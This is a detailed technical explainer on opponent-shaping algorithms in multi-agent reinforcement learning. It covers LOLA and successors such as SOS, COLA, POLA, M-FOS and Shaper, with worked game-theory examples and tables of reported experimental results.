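$\eta$ affects the outcome at the end of the run as well as at the beginning. The more player 2 cooperates, the more cooperation player 1 has to return, so reciprocating reduces player 1's payoff more. When player 2 always cooperates, full reciprocity is stable only if $\eta$ is at least 0.5. At $\eta=0.4$, $r$ settles at 0.75, which is enough to keep player 2 cooperating. The resulting split is extortionate, with player 1 averaging −0.75 and player 2 averaging −1.5.

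LOLA can produce reciprocity only if agents have some memory, or some other way of responding to what their co-players do. Without memory, player 2's slope is −1 whatever player 1 does, so the mixed derivative is zero, the correction vanishes, and a LOLA agent defects just as a naive learner does. The mixed derivative is exactly zero because of the payoffs used here. In general it is $R-S-T+P$, and in a prisoner's dilemma where this is nonzero, player 1 can speed up or slow down player 2's move towards defection. Player 1 still cannot reverse that move, because defecting gives player 2 a higher payoff in a single round whatever player 1 does.

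### Predicting a step without shaping it

Comparing LOLA with an older algorithm helps isolate what the shaping term contributes. In 2010 Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser proposed that each agent predict its co-player's next learning step and respond to the predicted policy. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) named this method LookAhead and showed that its gradient is the naive gradient plus the term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped. Unlike LookAhead, LOLA treats the co-player's step as something the agent can change.

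In the example, the two new terms have these effects on player 1's slope in $r$:

| Learning rule | Slope in $r$ | At the start of the run above |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $-q$ | −0.50 |
| LookAhead | $-q-\eta(2r-1)$ | −0.14 |
| LOLA, as published in 2017 | $-q+2\eta(2-r)$ | +1.66 |
| LOLA with both terms | $-q+\eta(5-4r)$ | +2.02 |

The LookAhead slope is the negative of the cooperation rate that player 1 predicts for player 2. A rate can't be negative, so the slope is never positive, and a LookAhead agent's reciprocity declines however accurate its predictions are. The agent predicts that player 2 will cooperate less but doesn't account for its own ability to prevent this.

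Letcher and colleagues compared the rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents remembered one round, and their starting policies were scattered around a cooperation probability of one half. Over 300 runs, LookAhead agents mostly defected, as did naive learners and agents using two other algorithms designed for stable learning. LOLA agents, here with both terms, mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged close to −1 per round. Since this form of LOLA differs from LookAhead only in the shaping term, this is good evidence that shaping produces the reciprocity and that anticipation alone doesn't. The experiment also bears on the question Foerster and colleagues left open, because agents still learned tit-for-tat when the dropped term was restored. That term matters mainly for stability, a known weakness of LOLA.

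### Experiments with exact gradients

For agents that remember one round, a computer can calculate the returns exactly. The agents' cooperation probabilities determine the chances $p_0$ of each of the four outcomes in the first round, and a matrix $P$ of the chances of moving from any outcome to any other. If $\rho^1=(-1,-3,0,-2)$ lists player 1's payoffs for CC, CD, DC and DD, then

$$V^1=p_0^{\top}(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\rho^1$$

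where $I$ is the identity matrix. This formula has exact first and second derivatives, so Foerster and colleagues could apply both learning rules without any sampling noise. They trained pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA agents from random starting policies, 50 runs for each, and then repeated the experiment with gradients that the agents estimated from play. The returns are averages per round, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

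| Pair | Gradient | Tit-for-tat | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Naive | Estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA | Estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

Most LOLA agents ended up cooperating in the opening round and after any round in which the co-player had cooperated. Naive learners defected in every situation. The returns are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat percentages. Naive pairs had an average return of −1.98, which leaves room for almost no cooperation. If 20.8 per cent of them had sustained cooperation, the average would have been about −1.79, so the tit-for-tat figure must measure something looser, perhaps a partial resemblance to tit-for-tat.

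Later work confirmed the result using a clearer definition of tit-for-tat. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) counted a pair as having found tit-for-tat only if it earned more than 80 per cent of the best possible reward and each agent cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the other defected. When agents stored their probabilities in a table, LOLA pairs met this standard, after some tuning, in all 20 runs at every payoff setting that made the game a social dilemma, while naive pairs never met it. When neural networks produced the probabilities, however, LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally.

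LOLA also needs a sufficiently high assumed learning rate, as the worked example would suggest. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, found that at an assumed rate of 0.03, every algorithm they compared in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned mutual defection, LOLA included. (Their parameters are log-odds, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 0.14 above.)

The correction is also useful in games that offer no scope for cooperation, such as matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play each side half the time. Let $x$ be player 1's lean towards heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads, and let $y$ be player 2's. Without memory, the expected payoffs are $V^1=xy$ and $V^2=-xy$. Naive learning moves player 1 towards the side player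 2 favours and player 2 away from the side player 1 favours, so the players circle the equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues show that in a game of this form every simultaneous step takes them further from it. The LOLA correction to player 1's slope is the product of $x$, −1 and $\eta$, or $-\eta x$, which always pulls player 1 back towards even play.

Foerster and colleagues ran the repeated version with one round of memory and $\gamma=0.9$. With exact gradients, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium 98.8 per cent of the time and naive learners never did. In the researchers' interpretation, an agent that leans towards one side may gain now, but its co-player will exploit the lean in the next learning step.

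### Does it pay to use LOLA?

Owners who choose between selfish and prosocial learners face a prisoner's dilemma themselves. To test whether agents gain by switching to LOLA, Foerster and colleagues paired different learning rules in the repeated game, using exact gradients. Each cell in the table gives the row learner's return, then the column learner's.

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
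| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An owner who switches from a naive learner to LOLA gains 0.71 if the other owner uses a naive learner and 0.50 if the other uses LOLA. LOLA is therefore the better choice either way, and the best joint result in the table comes when both owners choose it, so the choice of learner is no longer a dilemma. If only one owner switches, the other's payoff still rises, from −1.99 to −1.54, but by less than the LOLA owner's.

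LOLA invites an obvious countermove. If an agent can profit by anticipating a naive learner, perhaps another can profit by anticipating a LOLA agent. Willi and colleagues write the whole series as a recursion. In terms of returns, with $h_i^n$ as player $i$'s update at order $n$ and $\eta$ as the common learning rate, it is

$$h_1^{n+1}=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+h_2^n)$$

and likewise for player 2. At order 0 the agent expects no change in its co-player and is a naive learner. At order 1 it expects a naive step, which is LOLA, and at order 2 it expects a LOLA step. Each order brings in a higher derivative, and the second needs third derivatives of the returns.

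In the table, a second-order learner does worse than a LOLA agent, getting −1.17 rather than −1.04 against a LOLA agent and −1.46 rather than −1.28 against a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign, though not proof, that two LOLA agents may be in equilibrium among learners that follow gradients. The table does not pair two second-order learners. Willi and colleagues later tried higher orders against each other and found that they defected at a low assumed learning rate and diverged at a high one, so adding orders is not a dependable way to improve on LOLA. An adversary also need not follow gradients, and Foerster and colleagues expected that one that searched more widely for weaknesses could exploit LOLA, unless LOLA turned out to be an equilibrium among all learning rules.

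LOLA also competed in a round-robin tournament, in which each pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. Its rivals were two kinds of Q-learner, one of which tracks the joint actions of both players, and two methods that gradually shift a policy towards the better-valued action. One of the latter two, "Win or Learn Fast", changes its learning rate according to whether it is winning. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. The first result is encouraging because several of these rivals don't learn the way LOLA assumes. But all were established algorithms with settings from a 2002 paper, and none tried to shape its opponents, so the tournament gives little evidence of how LOLA would do against an opponent built to exploit it.

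### Estimating the correction from play

In most environments there is no formula for the returns, and agents have to estimate gradients from the episodes they play. The naive part of the update is an ordinary policy gradient. For the mixed derivative, Foerster and colleagues derived an estimator of the same kind. Writing $a_l^i$ for player $i$'s action at step $l$,

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t^2\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_l^1\mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(a_l^2\mid s_l)\Big)^{\top}\Big]$$

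Here $r_t^2$ is player 2's reward at step $t$. The two inner sums give the directions in which to change each player's policy parameters to make its actions up to that point more likely. Multiplying them by the reward picks out cases where player 2's reward depended on both players' choices in combination. For example, player 2 cooperates, player 1 responds by cooperating, and player 2 gets a higher reward in the next round. Over many episodes, player 1 learns from such cases that its responses affect what player 2 will learn.

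The estimator is correct on average, but it multiplies each reward by two sums that grow longer as the episode goes on, so individual estimates are very noisy. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes, kept both policies fixed within each episode and subtracted a learned baseline from the returns. Even so, the LOLA pairs' average return in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from −1.06 to −1.17, and its spread across runs nearly doubled. OpenAI listed the memory and computing power that such batches require among the method's drawbacks.

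More recent methods avoid the mixed derivative. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), Duque and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can get the effect of one form of opponent shaping from an ordinary policy gradient by modifying the advantage. The added term is a product of the agent's own past advantages and the co-player's current one. This change can be used in PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update, and with more than two agents.

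Foerster and colleagues tested the sampled version of LOLA in the Coin Game, where a recurrent neural network chose each agent's moves and the agents had to learn what cooperation was. Over ten training runs, naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. In LOLA pairs, about 80 per cent of the coins matched the collector's colour, and the agents scored many more points. If a share $s$ of coins go to the matching agent, each coin adds an average of $2s-1$ to the pair's combined reward, which is 0.6 at 80 per cent, out of a possible 1.

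These figures show that the agents cooperated, but not whether they would have stopped if a partner began taking their coins, which is what reciprocity would mean in this game. When Zhao and colleagues ran a later version of LOLA in a Coin Game on a 3 by 3 grid, the agents quickly learned to defect and training became highly unstable. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, but the Coin Game evidence for LOLA is clearly weaker than the evidence from the prisoner's dilemma.

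### When the co-player's policy is hidden

So far player 1 has been able to read $\theta^2$ directly. That is realistic if one developer trains both agents, and much less so if they belong to rivals. Foerster and colleagues therefore had each agent infer its co-player's policy from the actions it observed, a practice known as opponent modelling. Player 1 looks for the parameters that would have made player 2's observed actions most likely:

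$$\hat\theta^2=\arg\max_{\theta^2}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta^2}(a_t^2\mid s_t)$$

Player 1's estimate of player 2's parameters, $\hat\theta^2$, is a maximum-likelihood estimate. If player 2's policy depends only on the previous round, player 1 can compute the estimate by counting. For example, if player 2 cooperated in 30 of the 40 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, its estimated probability of cooperating in that situation is 0.75. If the model of player 2 is a neural network, player 1 fits it by gradient steps, with the situation as the input and player 2's action as the label. Player 2 keeps learning, so old observations go out of date and player 1 keeps refitting its model to the most recent ones. It then uses $\hat\theta^2$ in place of $\theta^2$ in the LOLA update.

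Opponent modelling is a much older and broader field than opponent shaping. Willi and colleagues distinguish methods that sort opponents into known types, methods that predict an opponent's actions, and methods that reason about what an opponent believes about others. An agent can use any of these just to find its best reply, which in a social dilemma may well be to defect. If the model shows that player 2 cooperates half the time whatever player 1 does, an agent that only wants the best reply will defect in every round. Shaping requires a prediction of how player 2's policy will change and how that change depends on player 1. To make this prediction, the agent needs a model of player 2's current policy, player 2's reward function to calculate $V^2$, and an assumption about how player 2 learns. LOLA agents with opponent modelling still get the last two from the designer. In 2017 OpenAI listed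 inferring a co-player's rewards and network architecture as future work.

In the Coin Game, LOLA agents that had to infer each other's policies collected coins of their own colour about 60 per cent of the time. By the same calculation as before, that yields 0.2 per coin, a third of what agents with direct access achieved. Training was also less stable. Estimation error is part of the problem, but observed actions also can't reveal a network's exact parameters, since many different settings produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not any action probability. Because LOLA computes its update from parameters, two equally accurate models of a co-player can lead to different updates, as Zhao and colleagues later demonstrated.

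Even with a perfect model of the co-player's policy, LOLA would still have to assume how the co-player learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this need to know the co-player's learning rule as a significant limitation, along with LOLA's noisy higher-order derivatives and the fact that it considers only the immediate effect on the co-player's updates.

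## Where does LOLA's update go wrong, and what corrects it?

A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner. In most of the experiments so far, the co-player was another LOLA agent making the same assumption. This mistake does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but in other games it can leave both agents worse off than two naive learners would be.

### Two agents that each expect the other to yield

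Letcher and colleagues built the tandem game to show this. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push on their pedals with forces $x$ and $y$, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. They move together only if $x\approx -y$, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Each rider tries to minimise a loss, which is a return with the sign reversed:

$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

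Let $s=x+y$. The two losses sum to $2s^2-2s$, which has a minimum of −0.5 at $s=0.5$. Naive learners stop at $s=1$, where the losses sum to 0, because the slope of each rider's loss with respect to their own variable is $2s-2$.

A LOLA rider also takes account of the other's next step. If player 1 pushes harder, player 2's slope rises by 2 per unit of force, so player 2 will ease off, and this lowers player 1's loss. The correction in its 2017 form subtracts $4\eta s$ from player 1's slope, which becomes $2s-2-4\eta s$. Two LOLA agents therefore settle at

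$$s=\frac{1}{1-2\eta}$$

At $\eta=0.1$ that is 1.25, and the summed loss is 0.625.

If player 2 were a naive learner with a learning rate of 0.1, player 1's assumption would be correct. The total force would settle at about 1.11, and after that player 1 would push a little harder at every step while player 2 backed off by the same amount. Player 1's loss would fall without limit. When both players use LOLA, each pushes harder, expecting the other to yield, and neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

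Their own version of LOLA restores the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped, and it overshoots further, to $(1-2\eta)/(1-4\eta)$, which is 1.33 at $\eta=0.1$. Over 300 runs at that $\eta$, its loss averaged 4/9 per rider, as the formula predicts. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the overshoot but also slows learning, because in their setup $\eta$ is also the agents' own learning rate.

The points with $s=1$ are stable fixed points of the game. At such a point, every player's gradient is zero and the Hessian, the matrix of the gradients' derivatives, is positive semidefinite. This is roughly like the bottom of a valley, but for several losses at once. Naive learners that reach one of these points stay there, but LOLA's shaping term usually isn't zero there, so it pushes the agents away.

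### Turning shaping down near an equilibrium

LookAhead, which predicts the co-player's step without trying to change it, does stay at stable fixed points, but it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS). Let $\xi_0$ be the LookAhead gradient of all the players together and $\chi$ the shaping term. SOS follows

$$\xi_p=\xi_0-p\,\eta\,\chi$$

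where $p=0$ gives LookAhead and $p=1$ gives LOLA with both terms. The algorithm chooses $p$ afresh at every step, using the smaller of the values that two rules allow.

One rule keeps the update from turning against LookAhead. If the shaping term pulls the other way, SOS limits $p$ to

$$p\le\frac{a\,\lVert\xi_0\rVert^2}{\langle\eta\chi,\xi_0\rangle}$$

for a constant $a$ between 0 and 1. In the tandem game at $s=1.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, LookAhead gives each rider a slope of 0.32, so both ease off. LOLA subtracts 0.48, which leaves −0.16, so both push harder. With $a=0.5$, SOS cuts $p$ to one third. The slope is then 0.16, and both riders ease off at half LookAhead's pace.

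The other rule applies close to a fixed point. Once the length of the naive gradient $\xi$ falls below a threshold $b$, SOS caps $p$ at $\lVert\xi\rVert^2$, so shaping fades out as the agents approach the fixed point.

In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS always reached the line $s=1$, with losses averaging 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, its policies and losses were almost identical to LOLA's.

SOS also has a convergence guarantee, which LOLA lacks. Letcher and colleagues proved that if the learning rate is small enough, SOS converges to a stable fixed point whenever it starts close enough to one. They also proved that SOS converges only to fixed points of the game, and almost never to a strict saddle, which is a fixed point that is unstable in at least one direction.

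The convergence theorem covers only starts near the fixed point and small enough learning rates, without specifying how small. It also requires the Hessian at the fixed point to be invertible. The tandem game's Hessian is singular because the riders can trade force along the whole line $s=1$, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the evidence for that game comes from the 300 runs.

More importantly for cooperation, the theorem applies equally to good and bad fixed points. In the prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues set $b$ low, at 0.1, to avoid bad ones. Shaping leads the agents to tit-for-tat, and a larger $b$ would have switched it off earlier.

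### Agents that predict each other correctly

SOS keeps LOLA's false assumption but limits the harm it does. Letcher and colleagues had suspected that this assumption caused the overshoot. If so, two agents that predict each other correctly should stop at the equilibrium. Willi and colleagues tested this.

One way to correct the predictions is to keep raising the order of LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that if the resulting updates and their derivatives converge, each agent correctly predicts the other's step in the limit. But the updates may not converge. In the tandem game with $\eta=1$ and both riders starting at zero, the step grows from 2 for a naive learner to 6 for a LOLA agent, then to 14 and 30 for the next two orders.

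An earlier algorithm, competitive gradient descent, seemed to give a formula for the limit. But Willi and colleagues showed that it instead yields higher orders of LookAhead, which involve no opponent shaping. In their experiments, agents using it defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

Their own method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), skips the series and looks for the update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ directly. The two are consistent if, for all parameters,

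$$f_1=-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}L^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2),\qquad f_2=-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2)$$

Two neural networks compute the two steps from both players' parameters. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of these equations at randomly drawn parameters, and requires only first and second derivatives. The agents then learn the game using the trained networks in place of LOLA's formula.

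In the tandem game at $\eta=1$, the mismatch was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA and practically zero for COLA. In the prisoner's dilemma at a rate of 0.03, however, COLA's mismatch was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for plain LOLA, so COLA did not achieve the consistency it was designed for.

Consistency did make learning more stable. In the game with losses $xy$ and $-xy$, which has the same form as matching pennies without memory, LOLA and SOS spiral outwards whenever $\eta$ exceeds 1. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent linear updates converge for any $\eta$, and do so faster as $\eta$ rises.

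COLA also sometimes improved the outcome. In an ultimatum game, player 1 proposes to divide 10 dollars equally or 8 to 2, and player 2 can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing. When agents assumed a high learning rate for their opponent, only COLA consistently reached the equal split. At low assumed rates, every method reached the unequal split.

In the prisoner's dilemma at a high rate, COLA came close to the best total payoff. Willi and colleagues call its policy a noisier version of tit-for-tat in one place, but write in another that COLA doesn't find tit-for-tat. Their evidence for cooperation is therefore better than their evidence for reciprocity.

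Consistency did not correct the overconfidence. The table shows where pairs of agents settle in the tandem game at $\eta=0.1$. The row for consistent agents follows from the formula that Willi and colleagues derived for linear updates.

| Learning rule | $x+y$ | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| Consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| LOLA, as published in 2017 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
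| LOLA with both terms | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Lowest possible sum | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At 1.17, each consistent agent correctly predicts that the other will not move. Each would lower its loss by pushing less if the other's force stayed fixed, but neither does, because each calculates that the other would respond by pushing harder. Correct predictions reduce the overshoot, but the attempt to shape the other agent is enough to keep both away from the equilibrium. Willi and colleagues call this a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

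### The same policy, a different update

LOLA's update also depends on how the policy is parameterized. In the worked example from the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 became more reciprocal only if $\eta$ exceeded about 0.14. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05 and we store player 2's cooperation probability $q$ as $\phi=q/2$. Player 2 behaves as before, but its slope in $\phi$ is twice its slope in $q$, and each unit of $\phi$ moves $q$ by two units, so a learning step changes $q$ four times as much. Player 1's slope in $r$, its reciprocity, then goes from −0.32 to +0.22, so it learns to reciprocate more instead of less.

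The way a policy is stored affects how fast an ordinary learner improves, but with LOLA it can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. Zhao and colleagues showed this by mixing the parameters behind the usual table of five cooperation probabilities, so that adjusting one probability also changed the others. The agents could still represent all the same policies, but LOLA never learned tit-for-tat.

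Their remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of a step by how much it changes behaviour. An ordinary gradient step is the best move on a straight-line approximation of the return, minus a penalty for distance travelled in parameter space. POLA uses the actual return and penalises distance between policies:

$$\theta^1_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\theta}\Big[V^1\big(\theta,\bar\theta^2(\theta)\big)-\beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_{\theta^1}\Vert\pi_{\theta})\Big]$$

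$$\bar\theta^2(\theta)=\arg\max_{\phi}\Big[V^2(\theta,\phi)-\beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi_{\theta^2}\Vert\pi_{\phi})\Big]$$

The second line is player 1's prediction of player 2's response to a candidate policy $\theta$. In the first line, player 1 chooses the candidate that does best given that response. $D$ measures how far two policies' action probabilities differ, and the two constants $\beta$ set how strongly each player is penalised for changing its policy. Every term depends only on how the policies behave, so two parameterisations of the same policies lead to the same new behaviour, as long as each maximum is unique.

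Computers can rarely solve these equations exactly, so Zhao and colleagues approximated the solutions with repeated gradient steps. The table shows the agents' learned probabilities of cooperating, averaged over 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to those of Foerster and colleagues. CD means that the agent cooperated and its co-player defected.

| Rule and policy | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
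|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, mixed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, mixed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

With the mixed table, LOLA agents cooperated only after being exploited. POLA agents reciprocated in all three cases, though less strictly with neural networks. Against a co-player with the probabilities in the last row, an agent that defects once from mutual cooperation gains 1 and loses about 1.2 over later rounds, so the later loss is only just enough to deter defection.

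Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents recurrent networks that could remember the whole game. POLA pairs almost always cooperated, while LOLA pairs often learned to defect. In the Coin Game on a 3 by 3 grid, where LOLA had failed, POLA pairs came close to the maximum cooperative score. The researchers also tested for reciprocity, which the original Coin Game experiments had not done, by matching the trained agents against a fixed program that took every coin it could. The POLA agents responded by taking coins of both colours themselves.

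These results required a lot of computation. Each POLA update took 200 steps on the agent's own policy, and each step used three batches of 2,000 simulated episodes, so one update used 1.2 million episodes. A single Coin Game run took about a day on one graphics processor. The agents also had an exact simulator of the game to practise in.

### Adding the co-player's loss

Even a method that settles at the tandem game's equilibrium misses the best joint outcome, because each rider ignores the loss its pushing causes the other. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) have player 1 minimise $L^1+c_1L^2$ and player 2 minimise $L^2+c_2L^1$, using SOS for the updates. This resembles Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial weighting, except that the agents learn the weights as they play, and the weights can become negative. Each agent tracks how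 much the other's weight has changed relative to its own and uses that ratio to predict whether the other will reciprocate.

When both riders used the method, the weights rose to about 1 and each rider's loss fell to about −0.25, the best joint result. In a stag hunt that pays each player 4 for hunting together and 1 for foraging together, pairs using the method averaged 3.99, compared with 0.90 for LOLA and SOS.

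The method did worse against other kinds of learners, whose weight on their co-player's loss is fixed at zero. LOLA exploited it in the tandem game. In the stag hunt, the method's weight turned negative against every other algorithm, and it received only the payoff of 1. An owner therefore has good reason to choose this method only if the other owner does too.

### What these corrections leave unsolved

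Zhao and colleagues point out that SOS and COLA still depend on how the policy is stored, and that POLA agents still mispredict each other's updates. They left combining the methods to future work.

Like LOLA, every method that differentiates through a co-player's update needs the co-player's reward function and learning rule. SOS, COLA and preference-based shaping also use the co-player's parameters directly. POLA can instead infer the policy from observed actions, and it did nearly as well that way, but it still assumes the reward function and learning rule. If the co-player learns by a different rule, the agent correctly differentiates through an update that the co-player never makes.

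An agent using these methods also looks only one update ahead, as in LOLA. None of the methods fully reconciles shaping with stability, since SOS protects an equilibrium by turning shaping off near it, while COLA keeps shaping and drifts away from it. In meta-learned shaping, an agent learns by trial and error how its behaviour affects a co-player over many updates, so it looks further ahead and does not need to know the co-player's learning rule.

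## Can agents shape others without access to their learning rules?

Researchers have found two ways for an agent to shape a co-player without knowing its learning rule. In the first, the agent plays against learning co-players repeatedly until it discovers how its own behaviour changes them. In the second, the agent assumes only that a co-player comes to favour actions with higher returns, and it influences which actions earn those returns.

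### A whole course of learning as one game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) defines a "meta-game" on top of the ordinary game, which it calls the inner game. Each move in the meta-game lasts for a whole episode of the inner game. The state of the meta-game is the set of all the agents' current policies. Agent 1's move is to choose its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its return from that episode. The co-player then updates its policy by whatever rule it uses, which produces the next state.

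Let $\mu$ be the meta-policy, agent 1's rule for choosing its next policy, and let $f$ be the co-player's learning rule. Over $M$ episodes, agent 1 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}V^1(\theta^1_m,\theta^2_m)\Big],\qquad \theta^1_{m+1}\sim\mu(\cdot\mid\theta^1_m,\theta^2_m),\qquad \theta^2_{m+1}=f(\theta^1_m,\theta^2_m)$$

Agent 1 never observes $f$ or differentiates through it, only the results. After $M$ episodes, which make up one meta-episode, agent 1 adjusts $\mu$ to raise its total reward, and a new co-player starts learning from scratch. As long as co-players keep using the same rule, this is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem, because the co-player's learning is part of the environment.

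The earlier example from the prisoner's dilemma shows what a longer view adds. Player 2 cooperates with probability $q$, which starts at 0.5. After each episode it changes $q$ by 0.1 times its slope, $2r-1$, where $r$ is player 1's reciprocity. Player 1 never cooperates after a defection, but it can choose a new $r$ for every episode. Here are three plans for a meta-episode of ten episodes:

| Player 1's plan | Player 1's average return | Player 2's average return |
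|---|---|---|
| $r=0$ throughout | −1.70 | −2.15 |
| $r=1$ throughout | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| $r=1$ for five episodes, then $r=0$ | −0.85 | −2.05 |

In the third plan, player 1 teaches player 2 to cooperate and then exploits that cooperation. In a longer meta-episode, player 1 could then alternate between $r=0$ and $r=1$. Player 2's cooperation would swing between 1 and 0.9, and player 1 would average −0.55. Player 2 would average −2.05, less than it could guarantee itself by always defecting. This is because each of its learning steps responds to a policy that player 1 is about to abandon. An agent that looks only one update ahead, as LOLA does, cannot plan such a sequence.

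### What M-FOS learned

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, learned a similar strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, its meta-policy was a small neural network that took both players' current policies as input and produced player 1's next policy. Each meta-episode covered 100 updates, and the researchers calculated the returns exactly. They trained the meta-policy in two ways, with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters networks at random and keeps the best. The table lists M-FOS's return first.

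| Co-player | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | not reported |

Against the naive learner, M-FOS began with tit-for-tat. Once the learner was cooperating enough, M-FOS alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner scored −2.14, below the −2 that an extortioner can force on its victim, because it adapted slowly. LOLA did much worse than M-FOS against the same kind of learner, scoring −1.30 to the learner's −1.52, even though it had an exact model of how that learner updated.

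Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a co-player that was given M-FOS's next policy and calculated a near-perfect reply. M-FOS could not profit from this co-player learning slowly, so it used a strategy close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson and earned an average reward of −0.71.

The paper's main comparison reports the better of the two training methods for each pairing, and there M-FOS beats LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. With PPO alone, the two scored almost the same, near mutual cooperation. LOLA can therefore be exploited, as Foerster and colleagues had suspected, but in this experiment finding the exploit took a broad random search.

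To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues had to control which opponents each agent trained against. Each agent started against only naive learners, and the researchers gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The pairs then mostly settled on tit-for-tat.

M-FOS's results also depend on which agent commits first. In a version of chicken where two players who both refuse to swerve lose 100 each, LOLA went straight with high probability after its first update, and M-FOS had to give way, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS also learned its opening policy instead of starting at random, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

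A policy for the Coin Game has far too many parameters for a meta-policy to read and write directly, so M-FOS used two recurrent networks. One summarised recordings of the last batch of episodes as a short list of numbers, and the other used that summary to play the next episode. M-FOS therefore no longer needed the co-player's parameters. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 each for two PPO learners. When M-FOS played a PPO learner, it scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62. M-FOS thus scored more than twice as much by exploiting a naive partner as by cooperating with a copy of itself, but the pair's combined score was less than half as high.

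### History and context

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of information that a shaping agent has to remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, and the agent needs it to respond to a defection. Context is what happened in earlier episodes with the same co-player, and the agent needs it to see how the co-player is changing and to guess what it will learn next.

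In the Coin Game, M-FOS splits history (memory within an episode) and context (memory across episodes) between two networks, and its context goes back only one episode. Khan and colleagues' method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network for both. This works because Shaper keeps its memory until the end of the meta-episode, when the co-player is replaced, whereas an ordinary recurrent agent clears its memory after each episode.

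Shaper learns through evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to a network's parameters, plays out whole meta-episodes with each noisy copy and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored best. The table compares Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, a simpler method from 2022 whose agent remembers at most one step. All three played against naive learners. The shaping agent's score is listed first. Scores are per step in the first two games and per episode in the other two.

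| Shaping agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 4.6, −3.4 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 3.1, 2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.4, −4.2 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6, 5.6 |

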